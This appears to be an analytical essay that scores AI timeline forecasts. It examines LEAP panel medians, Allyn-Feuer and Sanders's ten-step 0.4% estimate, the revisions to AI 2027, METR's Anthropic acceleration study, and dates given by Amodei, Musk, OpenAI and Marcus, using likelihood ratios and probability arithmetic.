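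When the eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The panel's median forecasts were as follows.

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was above the public's forecast and close to the other two forecasts, with more than seven months of the year left.

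The experts' two forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months, but going from 3.4 to 8 hours by the end of 2030 means doubling only about every three years and three months. The superforecasters' figures imply a slowdown too, with the doubling time rising from about seven months to about twenty. A forecaster who expects progress to slow that much should have a good reason, such as an expected shortage of computing power.

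Todd, a LEAP panellist, scored several of the panel's forecasts in October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, he had forecast 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast of 23% on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro was also well above average, but AI reached 53% a year early.

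These scores share a cause, like the four in the 2022 tournament, so they don't count as separate failures. Revenue is a somewhat different kind of evidence. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had $100 billion by July. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Their tendency to predict developments too late is clearest for AI's capabilities and much less clear for its economic effects.

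Whether AI counts as transformative also depends on its effect on the economy. In LEAP's tenth wave, run in June and July 2026, participants forecast the effects of different rates of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, even assuming rapid progress by 2030, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 and gave a 1 in 10 chance of growth of 10% or more. Many of these experts could expect AGI well before 2050 and still not expect growth by then to reach the 20% to 30% a year that Cotra counted as transformative.

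### A share mistaken for a probability

Some of LEAP's questions are harder to interpret. One described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match for the state of AI at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

A 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose title begins *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's*, pointed out that panellists had not given a probability. Suppose one panellist is certain that 23 in every 100 people will choose "rapid", and another thinks there is a 23% chance that all of them will. Both answer 23%, but the first sees no chance of a majority for "rapid" and the second sees a 23% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute has since corrected its report and its forum announcement, *Introducing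 LEAP*.

The same critic objected that the question had no option for progress slower than the slow scenario, in which AI already does a good deal of skilled work. The wording could have led panellists to treat that scenario as a minimum. A defender of the survey answered that panellists gave "slow" only 28%, so they can't have thought the scenario hard to reach. But the answers alone can't settle this, because the wording may have influenced them.

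Panellists had to give a probability for the AGI question, so it avoids the first mistake. But it dates AGI to when most panellists will agree that it exists, which could be years after a system meets the definition. The panel is also due to run for only three years, so panellists have to imagine how it would vote in 2050.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

Ted Sanders won about $4,200 in the 2022 tournament. The next year Sanders, then a research engineer at OpenAI, and Ari Allyn-Feuer, a director of AI products at the drug company GSK, entered an Open Philanthropy essay contest on how likely AGI was by 2043. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated 0.4% in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*.

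Part of the difference comes from how they defined the event. They took the contest to mean AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already widely deployed. This excludes superhuman AI that is too expensive for most work and cheap AI that can do only some jobs.

They split the forecast into ten steps and estimated the chance of each happening by 2043, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. Multiplying the ten estimates gives the chance that all the steps happen. The last column shows each estimate moved halfway to 100%.

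| Step | Their estimate | Halfway to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 80% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 70% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for work equal to a person's | 16% | 58% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 80% |
| Production of chips and power expands enormously | 46% | 73% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 85% |
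| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 85% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 97.5% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **12%** |

The answer in the halfway column is thirty times as high. Ten steps at 79% each give an overall probability of about 10%, and ten at 93% give nearly an even chance, though Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that readers would find it difficult to get above 10% because the probabilities required seem unreasonably high. A product of ten probabilities is very sensitive to errors that all go the same way.

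The low estimate comes mostly from the five technical steps. Their combined probability is 1.1%, so the chance would be only about 1% even with no danger of war, regulation or any other derailment.

The lowest estimate, the 16% for running costs, is based on a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a brain performs 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> calculations a second, and that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They expected hardware to improve by no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years, which would leave a thousandfold gap. AGI could close that gap only if it needed much less computation than a brain.

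They were 80% confident that AGI's needs would be within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's, in either direction. If we model this as a normal curve in powers of ten, its standard deviation is 4/1.28, or about 3.1. The chance that AGI needs at least a thousand times less than a brain is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-3}{3.1}\right)\approx 17\%,$$

where Φ is the share of a normal curve lying below a given point. This is very close to their 16%.

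Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion calculations a second, which is 5,000 to 50,000 times lower. Centring the same curve on his figure raises the chance of affordable running costs to about 65%, but it raises the final probability only from 0.4% to 1.6%. To get a much higher probability, someone would have to disagree with the estimates for several steps at once.

### Whether the steps were really conditional

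Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum said the argument commits the "multiple stages fallacy". People who split an event into many steps tend to judge each step by today's conditions, when they should assume the earlier steps have already succeeded. One critic asked why the chance of cheap running costs should be only 16% in a world that already has the algorithms for AGI. Even expensive AGI could help design better chips and more efficient software.

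The size of this error could be large. Suppose AGI is either easy or hard to build, with even odds. If it is easy, each of five technical steps has a 75% chance, and if it is hard, each has a 5% chance. Each step then has a 40% chance when judged alone, and multiplying five of those gives 1%, about what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders got. The correct figure is

$$\tfrac12(0.75)^5+\tfrac12(0.05)^5\approx 12\%.$$

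Success at one step is evidence that AGI is easy, so it makes success at the next more likely. A forecaster who correctly accounts for this should give the first step 40%, the second 71% and each of the rest about 75%. Including Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates for the five possible derailments would lower the 12% to about 4.5%, which is still more than ten times their answer.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection. They admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but said their estimates took success at earlier steps into account. For instance, they assumed that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's. But they doubted that AI would speed up hardware much, because chips are nearing physical limits on energy efficiency. They also argued that AGI makes some later steps less likely,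 since governments would have more reason to regulate it and rivals would have more reason to go to war.

One forum member thought it unfair to call this a fallacy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said their probabilities were conditional, and an outsider can't tell whether they failed to imagine a world with AGI algorithms or imagined it and were still pessimistic.

That is a fair defence of their reasoning, but it doesn't make the result robust. An estimate of 0.4% requires confidence that no common cause, such as AI that speeds up research, would make most of the technical steps succeed together. Even a 5% chance that each of the ten steps is more than 90% likely to succeed would add nearly two percentage points, several times their whole estimate.

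### What the tournament results can support

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cited their past forecasts as evidence that readers should take them seriously, but acknowledged that luck had played a part. Sanders had placed first of about 1,000 in forecasting US economic output in 2014. He also won a top prize in SciCast, a science and technology forecasting tournament, where he placed 15th of roughly 10,000 people who signed up, though most did not stay active.

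Allyn-Feuer listed individual predictions, including a January 2020 warning that the new coronavirus could cause a pandemic and kill tens of millions. That June, he thought effective vaccines would probably be in wide use by the end of the year. He also correctly predicted that companies would not be selling highly automated self-driving cars by 2021. These successes include events that came quickly and a technology that came late, so they don't suggest that he leans toward early or late dates. But he chose them himself and said that other predictions had gone less well, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

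Sanders's results are better evidence of skill, and SciCast's subject is closer to AI than economic output is. Still, his results can't confirm a probability as low as 0.4%. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.4% to many independent events that each have a 4% chance of happening. It takes 74 such events for the chance that none happens to fall below 5% (0.96<sup>74</sup> ≈ 0.049), so a perfect record over fewer events could easily be luck. AI events that skilled forecasters consider unlikely also sometimes happen, as did the Olympiad gold by 2025 to which superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance.

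Most questions in forecasting tournaments are also about whether something will happen, while the argument for 0.4% needs good answers about what would happen if something else did. These skills may differ. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems of the time were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. People may not share this weakness, but a tournament without conditional questions couldn't reveal it if they did. Sanders did place fourth in a SciCast contest on conditional forecasts. That result is more relevant to the essay than his better-known ones, but one contest is weak evidence of skill at forecasting chains of ten steps over twenty years.

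We may not learn much about the 0.4% forecast from the outcome either. If the deadline passes without transformative AGI, the result will favour that forecast over a judge's 10% by 1.1 to 1, and over a judge's 45% by 1.8 to 1. If transformative AGI arrives in time, the result will favour the judges' forecasts by 25 to 1 and more than 110 to 1, respectively.

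## AI 2027 and the dates given by heads of AI companies

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders showed every step behind their very low forecast. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of an early date, also came with extensive supporting analysis, but many people remember only the year in its title. It describes a fictional company called OpenBrain whose AI systems take over its programming and then its research. In the story, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence, far beyond human ability, during 2027.

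Heads of AI companies have given dates just as early as those in AI 2027, usually without probabilities. AI 2027 includes many more numbers, so other people can check its forecasts much more closely.

### Why the scenario kept 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 when he and his co-authors began the first draft of *AI 2027* in January 2024. His co-author Eli Lifland says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the story's overall timeline was close to that median.

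In February 2025, two months before AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028. Lifland's was 2031 by the time the scenario came out. The authors kept the story set in 2027, which they still considered the most likely single year, and added a note to its front page in November 2025 to make this clear. One author later recalled that most of them had modes of around 2027 or 2028.

Lifland helped write a story in which superintelligence arrives more than three years before his own median for AGI. He told AXRP that he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. A vaguer story would have been more likely to come true, but he thought a specific one was worth working through even if it was unlikely.

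The authors wrote the story one period at a time, deciding what would happen next, then scrapped it and started again. A reader pointed out that this method tends to produce dates that are too early. Suppose a story has four stages, each most likely to take six months but capable of taking much longer. If the length of each stage follows a gamma distribution (the lopsided curve that Grace and colleagues fitted to their survey answers), its median could be about ten months and its mean twelve.

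An author who gives every stage its most likely length can end up with an unlikely date. That story would finish in 24 months, but if the stages are independent, the most likely total is 42 months, the median is 46, and the chance of finishing within 24 is only about 5%. The gap is smaller if a fast first stage makes the later ones faster too, which is plausible when the AI from one stage does the research for the next.

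### How newspapers overstated the delay

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that AI 2027's authors had pushed back their forecast. The Guardian wrote in its headline that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, replied with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists what the newspapers got wrong.

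The main mistake was to compare the authors' old mode with a new figure that was not a mode. The table shows how much this matters for Kokotajlo's forecast. Like the project, it treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year.

| What is compared | Spring 2025 | Early 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mode and new mode | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Old median and new median | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2½ years |
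| Old mode and new median | 2027 | December 2030 | about 3½ years |

He really had moved his date, and the median moved by more than the nine months that had passed. But mixing the two kinds of date makes the delay look a year longer than it was.

The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror also mistook the default forecast on the project's website for Kokotajlo's, when it used Lifland's estimates. The date shown wasn't Lifland's median either, because the website calculated it by setting each input to its median, and the result can differ from the median of all the possible dates. In the four-stage example, setting every stage to its median of ten months gives a total of 40 months, while the true median is 46. The AI Futures Project accepted some responsibility, because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

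These single figures don't show how uncertain Kokotajlo was in early 2026, when his 80% range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord's essay for Forethought divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% in all later ones. A government that planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would probably be planning for the wrong term.

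Ord cites the disagreement between Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, who in 2023 each gave a probability distribution for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the three distributions overlapped a good deal, and Ord thinks a simple average of them would be a reasonable forecast. By the time he wrote, Kokotajlo had moved to later dates and Erdil to earlier ones.

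He also argues that a wide distribution should change what people do. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the same companies will probably be in the lead and the same president in office. If it arrives in 2035, a stock-market bust may have removed today's leading companies, and China will have had 13 years under export controls to build its own chip industry. A plan that depends on today's politicians and companies may be useless by then. This is a good reason to prepare for several dates, but it isn't evidence about where the middle of the distribution should be.

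### The authors' dates since 2018

Both main forecasters have changed their medians many times. The table uses the AI Futures Project's history of these changes, which is based partly on public statements about slightly different events, such as the automation of nearly all remote jobs. The project inferred Kokotajlo's first median from his estimate of a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040.

| When they gave it | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
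|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland initially forecast a late date, partly because in 2021 he assumed that people who worked on AI safety were a self-selected group with a bias towards short timelines, and adjusted for it. He changed his mind the next year, after badly underestimating AI's progress on the tests MATH and MMLU. In late 2024 he moved his forecast to 2032 because of a draft of the scenario's timelines model and higher scores than he expected on a test of AI research skills.

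Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 when Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic convinced him that AI would have to close several more gaps between doing well on tests and doing real work. He added that a slowdown in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, had probably shaped his intuitions.

In August 2025 he moved to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, with whom he largely agreed. Greenblatt had explained his reasoning in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He extended the trend in METR's time horizon, assuming it doubles every 170 days, and found that AI would be four years away from doing month-long tasks with 80% reliability. That is about 8.6 doublings from a starting point of about 26 minutes. Greenblatt thought automation might begin to speed up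 AI research substantially around the time AI could do month-long tasks, but he wasn't very confident in a trend extended so far.

Lifland moved his forecast to a later date that summer because he had corrected errors in the timelines model and had seen evidence that AI tools slowed some programmers down. In November, he moved it to 2035 based on the first results from a new model.

Both men then reversed direction. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The passing of time can't explain a shift to earlier dates.

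None of the median dates for AGI that Kokotajlo has given since 2020 had passed by November 2026. The first to pass will be one from February 2024, when he gave AGI an even chance of arriving within about three years. So nobody can yet say that his dates were too early, even if they sound early.

### Grading the scenario's predictions

*AI 2027* described each period in detail, so it could be compared with events long before anyone built AGI. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added that newer data put the pace nearer 75%.

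A constant pace converts directly into a date, in the same way as stretching Kurzweil's waiting times:

$$\text{arrival}=\text{April 2025}+\frac{\text{wait in the scenario}}{\text{pace}}.$$

| Pace | All programming automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in the scenario | start of 2027 | end of 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

Leaving aside any help from automated research, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the true dates would be somewhat later because they expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly.

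The 65% depends on how they grouped the predictions. They first averaged within categories such as test scores, so that a category with many predictions wouldn't dominate. Averaging the individual predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

Like Kurzweil, they were also grading their own predictions, though they gave themselves a much lower mark. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came largely from test scores and the construction of data centres. The forecasters' own estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, the quantity that matters most to the story, was only 17% of what they had predicted. One of them replied that AI companies' revenue, which had been at 80% of the prediction, had since overtaken it. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but weaker evidence that AI can do research.

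Kokotajlo had tried this kind of forecast before in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. According to *AI 2027*, the essay got many things wrong but foresaw models that reason step by step, the use of more computing power to run models as well as to train them, broad export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million.

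These hits are impressive and less obvious than Kurzweil's prediction that computers would get faster. But Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose them from a longer list and didn't say how many others missed. One author has since said that AI propaganda has been less effective than feared. The hits are evidence that Kokotajlo is good at seeing which developments will matter, but they can't show whether his dates tend to be early or late.

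### A curve that reaches infinity

In the summer of 2025, a pseudonymous critic on the Effective Altruism Forum published a detailed critique of the timelines model released with AI 2027. The model forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding work at 30 times the speed and one-thirtieth the cost of a human. One of its two versions extrapolated METR's time horizon and gave considerable weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

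On such a curve, if the first doubling takes *T* months, all the later doublings together take only a limited time:

$$T+0.9T+0.9^{2}T+\dots=\frac{T}{1-0.9}=10T.$$

If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 10*T* months. With a first doubling of five months, ten doublings take about 33 months and twenty take about 44. The extra ten doublings raise the target horizon about a thousandfold but delay reaching it by only eleven months, compared with fifty if every doubling took five months. The critic complained that the forecast depended mostly on the assumed curve, for which he saw little evidence.

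This is a serious objection, because AI 2027 could be badly wrong about how capable AI was, or how capable it had to become, and still give nearly the same date. Assuming a speedup makes some sense, since an AI that can do month-long tasks may already have most of the skills for year-long ones. But that reasoning doesn't show that 10% is the right figure.

Lifland agreed to several changes, which moved the median dates for a superhuman coder in the model's two versions from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. The revised versions gave about a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Lifland's own median had been 2030 from the start, because he had allowed for the chance that the model was flawed or had left something out. The critic was right about the model, but a reader who had relied on Lifland's own median would have had little to correct.

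### The update of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast dates much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

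They calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, which is roughly the result of attributing 80% of a doubling to AI (2<sup>0.8</sup> ≈ 1.74). That put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in the one of their models that forecast the fastest progress, which used Kokotajlo's estimates.

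This is like a PIT value below 0.04. If METR is right, people whom the press had treated as alarmists expected this milestone later than it came. But one milestone, which they singled out because it surprised them, can't show that their forecasts are generally too late.

AI 2027 forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI down. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo gave this only an even chance of happening before 2029. AI 2027 also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

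They checked the first date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |
| Extending recent progress in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growing speed-up from each gain in general ability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the growing share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
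| Extending the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent, because most rely on METR's estimate or on other information from Anthropic. An error in either source would move several of the dates at once.

Outsiders can't check that information. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, and that its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company did this to avoid helping competitors. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell by how much. OpenAI then released richer data about its own research and, on a measure similar to METR's main one, found only a small increase in the pace of progress.

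Both findings may be true, since the companies use different models and may work differently. But anyone who doubts METR's figure has good reason to prefer the fuller data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites other internal OpenAI figures. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could do there with 80% success grew much more slowly than the scenario or METR's trend implied. Naam attributes this to tests favouring tidy tasks that a computer can mark automatically, while real research is messy. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released any of similar quality, so he can't rule out that it is further ahead.

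Other people also moved their dates earlier, but they are a small group who know one another well. Mother Jones quotes warnings from Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, and notes that the two are married. When several people in such a group become alarmed in the same fortnight, their warnings should not be counted as fully independent opinions.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 at a little under 50%. He agrees with the direction of the updates but suspects that many people were correcting a failure to update earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, his summary of METR's findings, he notes that six weeks earlier Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. If these forecasters did update late, they had been conservative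 in Edwards's sense even while giving some of the earliest dates.

### Amodei's dates for 2026 and 2027

Dario Amodei has made a bolder claim than *AI 2027* does. In January 2025 he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. A month later he wrote that such AI would come "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)".

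Amodei's "most likely" could refer to the most probable date even if its probability was well below 50%, and "possibly" commits him to even less. His deadline of 2030 is far more informative. If "almost certainly" means 95%, he left only a 5% chance that such AI would take longer. Kokotajlo's median in early 2026 was December 2030, which left about a 50% chance. If 2030 ends without AI of this kind, that will be evidence for Kokotajlo's forecast over Amodei's by a ratio of about 10 to 1. The two men described slightly different systems and gave their forecasts a year apart, but those differences probably don't explain most of the gap between 5% and 50%.

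Whether Amodei was right depends on what counts as "powerful AI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It should be able to prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels, work alone on a task for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies, each faster than a person. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* uses his descriptions to make Anthropic's forecast testable. Greenblatt, who wrote it, gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true by early 2027.

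If Anthropic's prediction fails, that will be only modest evidence for Greenblatt over a forecaster who gave it an even chance, with a likelihood ratio of 0.94/0.50, or about 1.9 to 1. Success would favour the other forecaster by more than 8 to 1. Greenblatt gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished the company had made it more precise and had said what should happen along the way. *AI 2027* did both, and by early 2026 its intermediate predictions had already shown that progress was behind its schedule.

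By late 2026, AI had met some parts of Amodei's description better than others. Mother Jones calls the leading models superhuman at mathematics, and reports that a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, with Claude's help. But Amodei's description also requires AI to outdo the best people in most fields and to work independently for weeks. If Anthropic's models could already do this for AI research, METR should have found more than a doubling in the pace of progress. Amodei's window runs to the end of 2027.

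Amodei now writes as though the last stage has begun. His September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* says that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry", and calls for companies to control the speed of progress. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that a sequel sets out what Amodei thinks AI legislation should include. If companies or governments follow this advice and AI arrives in 2031, Amodei could fairly say that his forecast had assumed no slowdown. But he didn't state that condition in early 2025, while *AI 2027* now states it with each forecast.

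### Musk's dates and OpenAI's target

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has given dates that have already passed. In July 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In April 2024 he defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human, and said it would come "probably next year, within two years". These deadlines fell in July 2025 and April 2026, and AI was not smarter than the smartest person at everything by either date.

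Both of Musk's forecasts failed because the same thing did not happen, so they count as one error. If "probably" and "within two years" meant a 70% chance by April 2026, non-arrival favours someone who had said 10% over Musk by 0.90/0.30, or 3 to 1. That is stronger evidence that his forecasts lean early than anyone has for Kokotajlo's. But in 2022 Musk wrote that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, and this later date suggests that he has a fairly wide distribution or that he gives dates without much thought.

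OpenAI's best-known date, March 2028, is a target for having an automated AI researcher rather than a forecast. When its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the target in October 2025, he said the company might totally fail to meet it. A company may set a target that it expects to meet nine times in ten, or one that it expects to miss but thinks will make people work harder. March 2028 therefore can't be read as anyone's median forecast, just as Yudkowsky's target of 2005 was not his forecast.

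OpenAI's target still suggests that its leaders consider the date possible and are prepared to spend money on it, but projects often finish late. If OpenAI produces its automated researcher in 2029, it will have missed its target, and the miss will help in judging its next one. The updated *AI 2027* forecast puts a superhuman AI researcher earlier than OpenAI's target date for an automated one, although *AI 2027* probably uses a stricter definition.

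### Commercial interest and inside knowledge

People who run AI companies benefit from giving early dates, because a company that seems close to AGI can raise money and hire more easily. Anthropic had a particular reason to impress investors in November 2026, when it listed its shares on the stock market (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). Amodei also had political reasons. He gave his January 2025 date in an essay arguing for stricter export controls on chips, and such controls seem more urgent if powerful AI is two years away.

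But the same people know more than outsiders because they see models months before the public does. Mowshowitz passes on the argument that the recent acceleration is clear only if one includes models that Anthropic had not released. Kokotajlo's history fits this. In 2022, the year he joined OpenAI, his median forecast moved from 2029 to 2027. He kept it there after he left the company and no longer had an employer's product to promote.

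A chief executive's prediction of AGI within three years is some evidence even when the company benefits from it, but its strength depends on how often the executive would make it without private evidence to support it. Suppose executives whose private evidence points to AGI within three years say so publicly 90% of the time, and those whose evidence points to a much later date still say "three years" 60% of the time because it helps the company. Hearing "three years" then favours early arrival by 0.90/0.60, or only 1.5 to 1. If the second group would say it just 10% of the time, the ratio is 9 to 1.

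Statements that go against the speaker's interest are more credible. OpenAI had an incentive to publish a large speed-up but published a small one, which makes its data more believable. Amodei's call to slow down is a less clear case because it could reduce Anthropic's sales, but rules that limit the pace of progress can also protect the leading companies.

METR takes no money from AI companies, but its inside knowledge depends on access from Anthropic. The best evidence for the earliest current dates therefore comes from one company's data, most of which only that company and a few visitors have seen. METR also disclosed that one co-author of its report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and turned it down, and it says its rules would now require such a person to withdraw. None of this shows that its estimate is wrong.

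### The same test for a sceptic

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, also predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2025, and by most definitions he was right. This is little evidence that he forecasts better than most rivals. If Marcus gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving in 2025 and someone with early dates gave it 3%, non-arrival favours Marcus by only 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02 to 1. It favours him by about 2.5 to 1 over someone who took Musk's "probably next year" to mean 60%.

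Marcus has also put money on his views. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage gives $20,000. Considering only the money, the bet is fair when the probability *p* of success satisfies

$$2{,}000\,p=20{,}000\,(1-p),\qquad p=\tfrac{10}{11}\approx 91\%.$$

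Marcus would profit on average from these terms if the chance of success were anything below 91%, so his accepting them tells us almost nothing about his own dates. Brundage's acceptance is much more informative, because the money alone would make the bet worthwhile for him only if he put the chance above 91%.

Gary Marcus made his most famous claim in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay published in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He gave no measure of progress and no deadline, so nobody can score the claim, but people who took him to mean that progress was about to stall would have been badly wrong. A forecaster who predicts early dates would deserve the same criticism for a claim that vague and that far from what followed.

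Two months later Marcus offered Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2029, but Musk did not accept. To win, Musk would have needed AI to pass at least three of five tests, including understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. This is a much better forecast because it has a deadline and a way to settle it. If AI passes by 2027, Marcus's forecast will clearly have been too late. If 2029 ends without AGI, and Marcus had given it a 10% chance, the result will favour his forecast over a 50% forecast by 1.8 to 1 (90% against 50%).
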